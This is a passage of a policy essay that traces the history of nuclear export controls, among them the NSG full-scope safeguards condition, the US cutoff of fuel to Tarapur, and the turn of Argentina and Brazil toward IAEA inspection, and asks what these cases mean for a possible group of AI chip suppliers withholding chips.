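# Nuclear Suppliers Group Export Conditions, the 2008 India Waiver, and What They Imply for AI Chip Suppliers

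## The treaty, the inspections and the suppliers' group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an association of 48 governments that coordinate the conditions on which they sell reactors, nuclear fuel and related goods abroad. Since 1992 its main condition has been that a buyer open all of its peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five states recognised as nuclear-weapon states by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) are exempt from this condition. In September 2008 the NSG also exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT, and kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors.

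The episode bears on a proposal to restrict sales of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. A few states control the supply chain for these chips. If governments ever agreed on a treaty to limit dangerous AI work, those states could refuse to sell chips to any country that stayed outside it. It is unclear whether this would persuade outsiders to join or mostly push them to find another seller or make their own chips. It is also unclear whether the suppliers would keep refusing if one of the outsiders was a large market and a sought-after ally. Nuclear suppliers have faced versions of both questions for half a century.

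### The bargain and its cut-off date

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides states into two classes with different duties. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand such weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspection by the IAEA to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they get the commitments in Articles IV and VI. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

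Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so under the treaty it is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though it has nuclear weapons. To join, it would have to give up those weapons and open all its nuclear material to inspectors. The same applies to Pakistan and to Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal.

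Changing the treaty's cutoff date would require an amendment, which is nearly impossible to pass. A majority of all the parties would have to vote for it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The same governments would then have to ratify the change, and it would bind only the parties that ratified it. So when some suppliers later wanted to trade with India, they had no realistic way to change India's status under the treaty, but they could change their own export rules.

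### What exporters must ask for

Under Article III.2 of the treaty, each party, with or without nuclear weapons, undertakes not to provide nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material that can sustain a chain reaction. The duty also covers sales to states outside the treaty. It matters most there because such a buyer may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligation, as a working paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) points out.

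How much inspection the seller must ask for depends on how one reads the article's phrase "the safeguards required by this Article". The article's first paragraph requires inspection of everything a non-nuclear-weapon party has, so the phrase could be read as requiring the same of a buyer outside the treaty. The main exporters settled on a narrower requirement. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of exporting states that first met in Vienna in 1971 under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger and now has 39 members, drew up a "trigger list" of goods that may be exported only under safeguards. For a sale to a non-party, its members ask that the goods and any nuclear material that passes through them stay under IAEA safeguards, that the material not be used in explosives, and that the buyer re-export to other non-parties only under safeguards.

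These conditions attach to the exported item. They do not cover a plant that the buyer built with its own people and materials, so a seller can comply fully with Article III.2 while the rest of the buyer's programme goes uninspected. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered for the Group's chair at that year's NPT review conference, notes that the article also omits technology, such as reactor design information, and dual-use goods, which have both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses. The article could not bind exporters that had not joined the treaty, which in the 1970s included France.

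### One reactor inspected, or both

Suppose a state outside the NPT has two reactors. It bought the first, along with its fuel, from a foreign company. Its own engineers built the second and run it on uranium from the state's own mines.

Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors go only to the imported reactor. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how inspectors in this older system audit the operator's records, count and measure the fuel, and look for signs that someone has put undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium. Safeguards also continue to apply to the fuel after it leaves the reactor, so if the state sends spent fuel to its own reprocessing plant (which extracts plutonium from used fuel), inspectors follow it there. No safeguards agreement covers the home-built reactor,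 so inspectors have no rights there, and the state can build bombs with plutonium from that reactor's fuel without breaking any safeguards agreement.

Full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA now calls comprehensive, cover both. The state must declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's 1972 model agreement gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it in peaceful use. The state can then no longer lawfully use the home-built reactor to make bomb material. The older agreements are stricter in one respect, because they forbid any military use of the items they cover. The NPT forbids only nuclear explosives, so a state can withdraw material from routine inspection to fuel a submarine, for example, if it makes arrangements with the IAEA.

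A state can evade full-scope safeguards by lying. Inspectors start from what the government has declared, and a hidden third reactor would not be in the declaration. Iraq was a party to the NPT when it ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, and the IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. Under full-scope safeguards, the state with two reactors can get plutonium for weapons only by cheating, whereas before it could do so openly.

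A state can also accept full-scope safeguards without being in the NPT. Mexico did so in 1968, before the treaty was in force, as part of a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. The Group's condition concerns inspection and does not strictly require NPT membership, so a non-party can meet it and stay outside the treaty. But it cannot meet the condition and keep a weapons programme, which is why the distinction has been of little use to India, Pakistan or Israel. Those three were the only states where the IAEA applied item-specific safeguards in 2024, and its finding that nothing had been diverted there covered only the items under safeguards. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists a separate type of agreement for the five nuclear-weapon states, which volunteer facilities for inspection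 and have no duty to open everything.

### How the Group works

Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India's test, and these meetings became the Group. They published common guidelines in 1978, but the Group was then inactive until 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly released archives that the Group of the 1970s was incomplete and became a working regime only in the 1990s.

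The group's rules, called the Guidelines, have two parts, each with its own control list. Part 1 covers goods made for nuclear use: nuclear material, reactors, plants for enrichment and reprocessing, and the related technology. The buyer's government must promise not to use these goods for nuclear explosives, to protect them against theft, and to pass them on only under the same conditions. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also have full-scope safeguards. Exports for enrichment and reprocessing carry extra conditions because both processes can yield material for a bomb. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. The Guidelines list factors for the exporting government to weigh, including whether the item suits its declared use and whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement.

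The Guidelines have no legal force until a government adopts them into national law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and that government decides under its own law. The Group's description of itself, circulated by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), states that the Group takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Members do tell one another about refusals, especially for dual-use goods, and a government that receives an application another member has already refused is supposed to consult that member first. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, explains that without such consultation a buyer could "shop around" until a government agreed. Reitmann also reports that members have been sharing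 less as relations among them have worsened, so this protection is probably weaker than it was.

The Group has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna looks after the documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website. Nobody checks whether members apply the Guidelines correctly, and there is no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. If a member makes a sale that breaches the Guidelines, the others will complain and its wider relations with them may suffer, but the Group itself has no penalty to impose.

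The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so in practice any member can veto a change to the Guidelines or the admission of a new member. Members cannot veto each other's exports, so a government that decides a sale falls within one of the exceptions in the Guidelines can go ahead even if all the others object.

### Why ask for everything, and why critics say "cartel"

The usual argument for requiring inspections at the buyer's other reactor begins with substitution. If a state with two reactors can import fuel for the inspected one, it can keep its own uranium for the other, and engineers trained at the inspected plant can go and work at the uninspected one. The imports can therefore make the weapons programme easier even if they never leave peaceful use. Treaty members also gave up the right to nuclear weapons partly in return for nuclear trade, and that part of the bargain is worth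 less if a state that kept its weapons can buy the same reactors. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference recommended the full-scope condition, and the treaty's members endorsed it in 1995.

A supplier that imposed the condition alone would lose the order to a competitor, so suppliers need to impose it as a group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) offered its members a "level playing field" in its slides for the 2026 review conference, and that is much of the commercial appeal of membership.

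Under this policy, a buyer that will not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities gets no new reactor, and its home-built plants carry on as before. A sale that required inspection of only the supplied reactor would at least have given the IAEA access to that one. Whether refusing the sale is worth losing that access depends on whether the buyer then accepts full inspection, goes without the reactor, or finds another supplier.

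Critics often call the Group a cartel because the sellers meet in private and agree on terms that buyers have to accept without having had any part in the discussion. Unlike an ordinary cartel, the Group does not fix prices or hold back output to raise its members' profits, and its members compete hard for reactor orders. Developing countries have long objected that the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the "fullest possible exchange" promised in Article IV of the treaty. In the same circulated description, which the IAEA published in May 2026, the Group acknowledges the concern and replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, that few NPT parties have been refused, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes.

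Reitmann adds that the European Union refused 0.04% of its exports on export-control grounds in 2022. That figure covers all controlled goods and omits sales for which nobody sought a licence, so it is weak evidence about nuclear trade. The Group still has a fair reply for treaty members, but it concedes the point for India, Pakistan and Israel, which the condition was bound to shut out.

People sometimes call a hypothetical chip suppliers' group a cartel in this looser sense, meaning sellers who agree on the terms of sale but don't fix prices. As with an ordinary cartel, the group's joint refusal to sell would hold only while every capable seller kept to it, and each could profit by breaking it.

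## Suppliers without a common rule and the fuel cut-off at Tarapur, 1974 to 1991

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, partly because, as Stewart notes, the two countries agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. The United States had supplied heavy water for the same reactor. Both suppliers had relied on an understanding that India would use their goods peacefully, and India maintained that a peaceful explosion complied with it. In the U.S. Senate hearing *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), Senator John Glenn recalled that Washington had told India in writing four years before the explosion that no American material was to go into a nuclear explosive.

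That July Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and his planning staff discussed bringing the main suppliers together. The Zangger Committee already had a trigger list, but its job was to interpret the NPT, and France had not joined the treaty and would not accept export rules based on it. So Washington started a separate group. It invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and kept the number small to make agreement more likely. Eight more governments joined over the next two years. The members decided against inviting Australia, because inviting one uranium producer would have meant inviting others, such as South Africa, Niger and Gabon. They also discussed bringing in customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

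### What France refused

The suppliers agreed fairly quickly on a trigger list and most of its conditions. The IAEA published the text in February 1978 as *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). It required safeguards on the exported items and on copies of the most sensitive plants, which were those for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. If a state bought one of these plants, any plant of the same type that it started up over at least the next twenty years would count as a copy. The rule on copies did not cover reactors.

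The main thing missing from the Guidelines was a requirement for full-scope safeguards. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of one and two more that would go along if France did. The Cold War was not much of an obstacle. When the Guidelines came out, Czechoslovakia and Poland attached letters saying they would sell to non-nuclear-weapon states only if safeguards covered all their nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union wrote that it would keep pressing the other suppliers to adopt the same rule.

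France held out for several reasons. It had stayed out of the NPT under a policy of national independence that dated from President de Gaulle, and it thought that tying exports to the treaty discriminated between buyers. French officials also did not want an equivalent of CoCom, the Western committee in which each ally could veto another's sales to the Soviet bloc. They were willing to harmonise conditions so that suppliers did not undercut one another on safeguards, but they saw even this as a departure from Gaullist doctrine. To show that France had become stricter, they pointed to the tighter safeguards in its contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, although a full-scope condition would probably have stopped that sale.

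In August 1975 British officials tried to find a way around the refusal by exploring a "contamination" rule, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. If a state reprocessed spent fuel from an imported reactor in its own plant, inspectors could already follow that fuel into the plant. The rule would also have given them rights over the plant itself, so inspections could have spread through a country's nuclear programme without any supplier demanding full-scope safeguards.

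According to Stewart, the United States did not believe the scheme would work. In the correspondence he quotes, it is largely a bargaining device. The hope was that France would find contamination almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards and accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only of states that wanted sensitive equipment and technology. France did not, and in late November 1975 it accepted guidelines with no full-scope condition. A state could also avoid the contamination rule by keeping imported material away from its own plants.

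### Fourteen years without a meeting

The suppliers had met in secret, and press leaks in 1975 made them look like sellers conspiring against their customers. They published the Guidelines partly to answer that criticism. France still opposed further meetings because it expected developing countries to suspect the Group of planning to change the rules. French officials told the British that they would not block another meeting if everyone else wanted one, but that it would revive the feeling that suppliers were ganging up.

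French reluctance only partly explains why the Group stopped meeting, since West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to continue. American policy explains the rest. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping the spread of reprocessing, and his administration had persuaded France to cancel the plant for Pakistan. American officials seem to have felt they had pushed France as far as it would go. They moved the discussion of reprocessing into a long international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the senior official responsible, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". After September 1977, the Group did not hold another full meeting until March 1991.

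Pakistan's purchases show one consequence of the gap. Pakistan had begun work on enrichment before France cancelled the reprocessing plant, and it bought mostly dual-use goods for this work, which the trigger list did not cover. The British government had signs as early as 1976 that Pakistan was seeking industrial electrical equipment for enrichment. But British officials worried about the effect of controls on ordinary trade, and they did not accept until October 1978 that they would have to restrict the exports. Britain then asked other governments, one at a time, to do the same, starting with five countries that it believed made the equipment and then six that might. It did not approach the Soviet Union because it feared giving Moscow an opening in Pakistan. Some governments agreed to impose controls, but coverage stayed patchy through the 1980s.

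Stewart thinks the Group would probably have become the main forum for controlling these goods if it had kept meeting. That seems right for the 1980s, but it is less clear that meetings would have helped at the start, because Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, about two years after the first warning, and any change to the Guidelines needed unanimous consent. When the Group took up dual-use goods in 1991, a working group drew up controls in nine months, but by then the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had given every member a reason to agree.

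### An American contract and a later American law

With no common rule, each supplier set its own. The United States chose the strictest rule available, and the first difficult case under it was Tarapur, a power station about 100 kilometres north of Bombay with two American-supplied reactors. These ran on enriched uranium, which India had to import. India's other power reactors used natural uranium, so Tarapur was the part of its nuclear power programme that depended most on a foreign supplier.

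In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium Tarapur would need for thirty years. India promised to use only American fuel there, keep it under safeguards, use it only for peaceful purposes, and not reprocess it without American consent. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States also obtained India's explicit commitment to use the fuel only for the power station's needs. By June 1980 the United States had sent more than 200 tons, and the State Department held that India had kept its side of the agreement. These commitments did not give inspectors access to the plants India had built itself.

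The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed on 10 March 1978, did make that demand. The House had passed it by 411 to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 3. Its key provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, bars exports of reactors, nuclear fuel and sensitive technology to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. The president could waive the condition if refusing an export would seriously damage non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. Congress then had sixty days of session to overrule the president by a vote of both chambers.

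Carter's officials had argued against a one-sided condition while Congress was writing the bill. They feared that customers would look for other suppliers or build their own plants, while the bill's main supporters in Congress expected more states to accept full inspection. The two sides agreed to keep the condition but delay it. It would apply to any licence application filed after 10 September 1979, and to any earlier application under which the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980.

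### The vote on the 1980 shipment

Two applications for Tarapur fuel, filed in September 1978 and August 1979, met the first deadline and proposed shipping before the second, in March 1980. But the US government took so long to process them that the second deadline passed before any fuel was sent. The State Department argued that Congress had meant the deadline to catch applications designed to evade the law, and that India should not suffer for American delays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports, read the deadline as absolute. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that the commission had voted unanimously in May 1980 that it could not approve the licences. Carter wrote in the margin that he too was "concerned about the wisdom of the earlier decision" to export the fuel.

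Carter authorised the exports anyway on 19 June. The two shipments totalled about 38 tons. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he cited the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as reasons to strengthen relations with states in the region.

Warren Christopher, the Deputy Secretary of State, made the fuller case at the U.S. Senate hearing. India had said it would be bound by the 1963 agreement only as long as the United States kept supplying fuel. If the fuel stopped, India might reprocess the spent fuel at Tarapur and might also remove the plant from inspection, which no state had done before. The United States would lose its veto over what happened to the spent fuel. Christopher added that the Soviet Union, which had just offered India $1.6 billion in arms on generous terms, might well replace the United States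 as supplier. The State Department predicted in its fact sheet for the hearing that a cut-off would lead India to get fuel elsewhere, recycle plutonium, or both.

Glenn, who chaired the hearing, thought that a shipment to India would make it extremely hard to refuse anyone else. Senator Abraham Ribicoff pointed out that the United States had already made two concessions, by declining to protest over the heavy water in 1974 and by sending fuel in March 1979, and had got nothing in return. India had broken off talks on full-scope safeguards. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, compared the position to blackmail. The spent fuel at Tarapur held over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India was in effect offering to leave it alone for as long as deliveries continued. But the agreement would expire in 1993, and India would then regard itself as free to use the plutonium anyway, so Rowen argued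 that continued deliveries would gain the United States only a delay.

Christopher's warning about the spent fuel was the strongest argument for shipping, because India had more or less announced the specific loss he described. Glenn's worry about precedent is harder to assess. The administration tried to address it by promising that the two shipments would set no precedent for applications filed after September 1979. Only three other applications from before that date, for Argentina, Spain and South Africa, were pending.

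On 18 September the House voted 298 to 98 to block the exports. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 not to block them, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from his plane, according to press reports collected in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Blocking the fuel required both chambers, so the exports could proceed. The White House said the result would support its talks with India on bringing all Indian facilities under safeguards.

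### France takes over the fuel

Only one of the two shipments arrived. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, gave the Indian account to the upper house of parliament in October 1982 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). The Americans told India that their law now prevented them from supplying fuel, and India replied that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. Rao said that India saw advantages in the agreement and preferred to keep it, but had warned that it would have to abrogate it unless the United States found a way to save it.

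In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the 1963 agreement and its safeguards otherwise unchanged. The proposal was odd, because Washington was also working in these years to persuade other states to stop nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. But the arrangement would let the United States obey its own law without giving India grounds to end inspection at Tarapur, and India would get its fuel without opening other facilities to inspection.

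France and India then argued over terms. India and the United States had long disagreed about whether India could reprocess the spent fuel and about what would happen after 1993. By Rao's account, the French did not object to reprocessing but wanted some safeguards to continue beyond 1993. Rao told parliament that India would refuse any such condition, even if the deal fell through.

France dropped its conditions, and its first fuel reached India in May 1983. *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian editorial of the time held in the Girilal Jain Archive, attributed this to France's wider interest in India, which had recently agreed to buy French Mirage fighter aircraft. The editorial accepted that the aircraft deal came first and was not a direct trade, but doubted that France would have dropped its conditions without the larger relationship. This is a newspaper's reading of French motives, though a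 plausible one. The fuel remained subject to item-specific safeguards, and India and the IAEA later signed a separate agreement covering French-supplied material, the IAEA's *Agreement of 11 October 1989* (1990). French supply lasted until 1993, and India later bought fuel for Tarapur from China and Russia.

### What the cut-off cost India

India's main loss was electricity. By September 1978, late American deliveries had forced Tarapur to run below capacity to save fuel, in a region where demand exceeded even the plant's full output. By August 1979, the stock of fresh fuel had almost run out. These details come from the State Department, which was arguing for the exports and had reason to stress the shortage. In the Rajya Sabha debate three years later, one member put the plant's output at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity and cited the prime minister's estimate that the fuel would last until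 1984. Rao did not confirm either figure. If the estimate was right, the French fuel came in time to prevent a shutdown, and the American refusal led to several years of reduced output at one power station.

Spare parts may have been a more lasting problem than fuel. India still needed components for its American-supplied reactors after it had found French fuel, and its "urgent request" for them prompted a new fight in Congress, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Resolution 198* (1983). India could use enriched uranium from any competent supplier, but parts had to fit a particular design, so a refusal to sell them was probably harder to get around.

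The dispute affected the rest of India's programme much less. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (May 1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, described India as "virtually free" of the need for foreign help in producing nuclear power. The report also gives the French view that denying technology pushes states to develop their own. There is some sign of this in India. During the 1982 debate an opposition member, Piloo Mody, called it childish to keep insisting on the American contract and urged the government to arrange a domestic supply of fuel. But India had wanted an independent programme long before 1978, and had already tested a device. The cut-off probably strengthened the case for self-reliance without being the main reason India sought it.

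India still depended on foreign suppliers in some areas. Another member, Jaswant Singh, complained in the same debate that India had spent six to eight years seeking French fuel for its experimental breeder reactor at Kalpakkam and still had none. France was evidently more willing to supply Tarapur, where Washington had asked it to step in, than Kalpakkam.

### What one supplier could achieve

The American condition failed to achieve its stated aim in India, which kept its home-built plants closed to inspectors. The US could threaten the output of one power station, but India valued its uninspected programme far more than that output, and another seller was available. The safeguards at Tarapur survived because France supplied the fuel. If France had also refused, India would have faced more pressure, but it might also have carried out its threat to treat the 1963 agreement as void, which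 would have put the existing inspections at risk.

Like the United States, Canada and Australia restricted nuclear exports. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the test, and from 1977 it withheld uranium from states that were outside the NPT or lacked full-scope safeguards. Australia's rules were stricter still. But both countries mainly sold natural uranium, and Tarapur needed enriched fuel.

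The law may have had more effect on other buyers. GAO counted twelve states that had ratified the NPT since the law passed, including Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia, and noted that Spain was moving towards full safeguards. It could not tell how much of this was due to American policy. It found that American companies were at some disadvantage because buyers feared Washington might change the terms again, but it could not estimate the lost sales.

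The Act also directed the president to seek common export policies among all suppliers, which was the obvious remedy for substitution. GAO found that the administration had never asked for the Group to reconvene. Some officials thought a meeting would be premature while the suppliers still disagreed, and were wary of the hostility the Group aroused among buyers. The administration instead raised the matter with suppliers one by one, and asked the 1980 NPT review conference to endorse full-scope safeguards as a condition of future supply, which the conference did not do.

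## Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accept inspection of everything

In the mid-1980s Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, like India, were outside the NPT and ran nuclear plants that inspectors could not enter, and some suppliers refused to sell to them for that reason. By 1994 all three had full-scope safeguards in force. If withholding nuclear goods can persuade a state outside the treaty to accept such safeguards, these cases should show it, but so much else changed in the three countries in those years that the suppliers' influence is hard to isolate.

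### The plants that inspectors could not enter

Brazil's uninspected programme grew partly out of a 1975 deal with West Germany, which agreed to build eight power reactors there and transfer a wide range of technology, including enrichment, for about 12 billion marks. It was the largest export order West Germany had ever won, in a year when unemployment there passed a million, and the government resisted American demands to cancel it. The deal required IAEA safeguards on everything West Germany supplied, but not on the rest of Brazil's nuclear programme.

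Under American pressure, Germany held back the gas centrifuge, which can enrich uranium to weapons grade, and offered a less efficient process instead. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste's *Das deutsch-brasilianische Atomabkommen von 1975 aus heutiger Sicht* (2013), a paper by the German parliament's research service, cites a 1988 analysis according to which Brazil's armed forces responded with a "parallel programme" closed to the IAEA. The navy worked on enrichment at Iperó, and a research institute in São Paulo worked on separating plutonium. Brazil had been interested in centrifuges since the 1950s, when West Germany delivered three, so the refusal probably did more to push the work into military hands than to create the ambition. The navy's stated aim was fuel for a submarine. José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science minister, believed that the air force would have designed any nuclear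 explosive.

Argentina had an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and was building a pilot plant at Ezeiza, in Buenos Aires, to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* puts the planned capacity at Ezeiza at 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two or three bombs. The spent fuel would have come from two power reactors, one German and one Canadian, and both sellers had kept a contractual right to veto the extraction.

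The 1978 American law cut Argentina and Brazil off from American reactors and fuel. Canada also insisted on full-scope safeguards and lost an Argentine order as a result. In 1979 Argentina chose West Germany to build its third power reactor, Atucha II, and Switzerland to build a heavy-water plant. Together they cost more than the Canadian offer, but neither seller asked for inspections of the rest of Argentina's nuclear programme. Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1984.

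### From presidential visits to inspections

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since colonial times, and much of their nuclear spending went on keeping up with each other. *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales 1995) describes how this rivalry ended. Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, drew on long talks with the officials who negotiated the agreements.

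The military governments of Argentina and Brazil signed a first nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980, a year after they had settled a dispute over the waters of the Paraná river. Little came of it until both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. The two met in November 1985 and declared that their programmes were purely peaceful. Between 1986 and 1988 they visited each other's closed plants, including Pilcaniyeu and Iperó. Each government told the other about its success in enriching uranium well before it told the public. At this stage the two countries wanted to build trust with each other and had no plans for inspections. Until 1989 none of their joint documents contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding".

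Foreign governments were not satisfied, and some suspected that the friendship was a cover. By 1990, Carasales writes, policy-makers in both countries had accepted that outsiders would want proper verification tied to the international system. On 28 November 1990 the new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, announced a common accounting system for all nuclear activities in both countries, a joint agency to run it, and negotiations with the IAEA. In a treaty of July 1991, the two countries formally set up the agency, known as ABACC, and gave up even "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which they had insisted they had a right to carry out. On 13 December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that applied full-scope IAEA safeguards in both countries. It came into force in March 1994.

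The design spared both governments some embarrassment. Each would have found it very hard to admit inspectors sent by its old rival, but could more easily accept a two-nation agency. Both also took on almost the same obligations as the NPT without joining a treaty they had denounced for two decades. Argentina then saw little reason to stay out of the treaty and joined in February 1995. Brazil joined in 1998.

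### Germany's new condition

On 9 August 1990, after the Argentine-Brazilian visits but before the agreement on inspections, the West German cabinet changed its export policy. Germany would no longer cooperate with states that kept nuclear activities closed to international inspection. Partners with existing agreements had five years to negotiate an adjustment.

Germany had refused for fifteen years to adopt such a condition, but by 1990 it had less to lose. Krause's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) describes how the Chernobyl accident had reduced the number of new reactor projects. Scandals over German companies that helped build a chemical weapons plant in Libya and supplied Iraq's weapons programmes had also already forced the government to tighten its export laws. According to NonPro Archive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), a summary of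 a British government file, a German diplomat told the British that the new rule would have minimal impact because Germany already asked for strong safeguards.

The new German policy had more than a minimal effect in Brazil. Heinz Riesenhuber, the German research minister, went there that autumn to discuss it. The Bundesregierung's *Zur Problematik des Deutsch-Brasilianischen Abkommens von 1975* (1990), a government reply to Green members of parliament, reports that Collor told him Brazil understood the German decision and was ready to negotiate. Collor said Brazil still rejected the NPT as an unequal treaty, which rich countries had also used to justify limits on technology for poorer ones. But it might accept comprehensive inspection on the basis of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the regional ban on nuclear weapons, which Brazil had ratified but not allowed to take effect. The German government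 answered that the legal route did not matter as long as inspectors could see everything. Riesenhuber reported on the talks on 22 October, and Collor and Menem made their announcement five weeks later.

Brazil had two unfinished German-designed reactors at stake, Angra II and Angra III, on the coast west of Rio de Janeiro. The 1975 agreement covered both. Work on Angra II resumed in 1994, the year the four-party agreement came into force, and Germany did not object.

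There are good reasons not to make too much of this sequence. In September 1990, before Riesenhuber reported on the talks, Collor had publicly sealed a deep shaft that the military had dug in the Amazon for a nuclear test. The German threat was also rather weak. When the Green members asked what the government would do if Brazil went on refusing, it said only that it would keep talking and judge the results later. Only a year earlier, Germany had extended the agreement for another five years, partly because Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear energy to peaceful uses. Under its own policy, it could not have ended the agreement before 1995.

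The evidence is weaker for Argentina. The country faced the same five-year deadline because of its unfinished German reactor, Atucha II, but the project was short of money anyway, and Carasales does not list the German decision among the reasons Argentina changed its policy.

### Elected governments, empty treasuries and foreign pressure

Carasales concludes that international pressure "was not a deciding factor". The American restrictions were a nuisance that both countries overcame, at some cost, by finding other sellers or making the goods themselves. As a career diplomat, Carasales had some reason to present the policy as Argentina's own choice, but the conclusion fits what was happening at the plants. Both countries had learned to enrich uranium despite the restrictions, and the Wisconsin Project judged in 1990 that each needed only more money to start producing bomb material before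 long.

Argentina and Brazil were short of money. Argentina put Ezeiza on indefinite hold in March 1990 for lack of funds, and Krause writes that Brazil's secret programme had the same problem. The shortage made the suppliers' conditions harder to evade, because a substitute seller or a home-built component usually costs more. Carasales makes this connection and adds that the suppliers were tightening their common rules at the same time, though he found no evidence that difficulty in buying technology was a major factor in the decision to accept inspection. Lack of money does not explain that decision, since a government can leave a plant half built without showing it to anyone.

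Civilian rule is the most common explanation, and it fits Argentina quite well. Defeat in the Falklands war of 1982 had discredited the armed forces, and Alfonsín's party thought nuclear power costly and unnecessary. The explanation fits Brazil less well. A study from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, finds that the return to civilian government in 1985 failed to clarify the purpose of the parallel programme, which continued through the economic crisis of the 1980s. Cooperation between the two countries had also begun under the generals. Dunlap's University of Chicago dissertation dates serious diplomatic efforts to nearly a decade before elections returned, while both countries continued to work on enrichment and reprocessing.

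Dunlap says Argentina and Brazil eventually gave up early-stage weapons programmes, while Carasales insists that neither ever had one. On either view, neither country had a bomb, so they were giving up the option to build one, a much smaller concession than suppliers wanted from India.

I think the most plausible reading separates the end of the rivalry from the acceptance of international inspectors.

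Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry for their own reasons, during a decade when supplier pressure achieved little. They did not need the IAEA to reassure each other, because ABACC could do that. Carasales writes that they "felt compelled" to bring in the IAEA as well, and outside pressure, including Germany's, probably influenced that decision. Some of the pressure was political and came from the United States. Menem had decided to align Argentina closely with the United States, and some difficult steps were easier to take because he knew the US government would welcome them.

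### South Africa gives up six bombs

South Africa had gone much further than Argentina or Brazil. A pilot plant near Pretoria, closed to inspectors, produced highly enriched uranium from the late 1970s, and by 1989 the government had built six bombs and part of a seventh. In the 1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, then refused to supply enriched uranium for Koeberg, the French-built power station near Cape Town. South Africa made its own fuel for the research reactor and bought fuel for Koeberg through dealers in Europe. As at Tarapur, the refusal raised costs but did not open any closed plant to inspectors.

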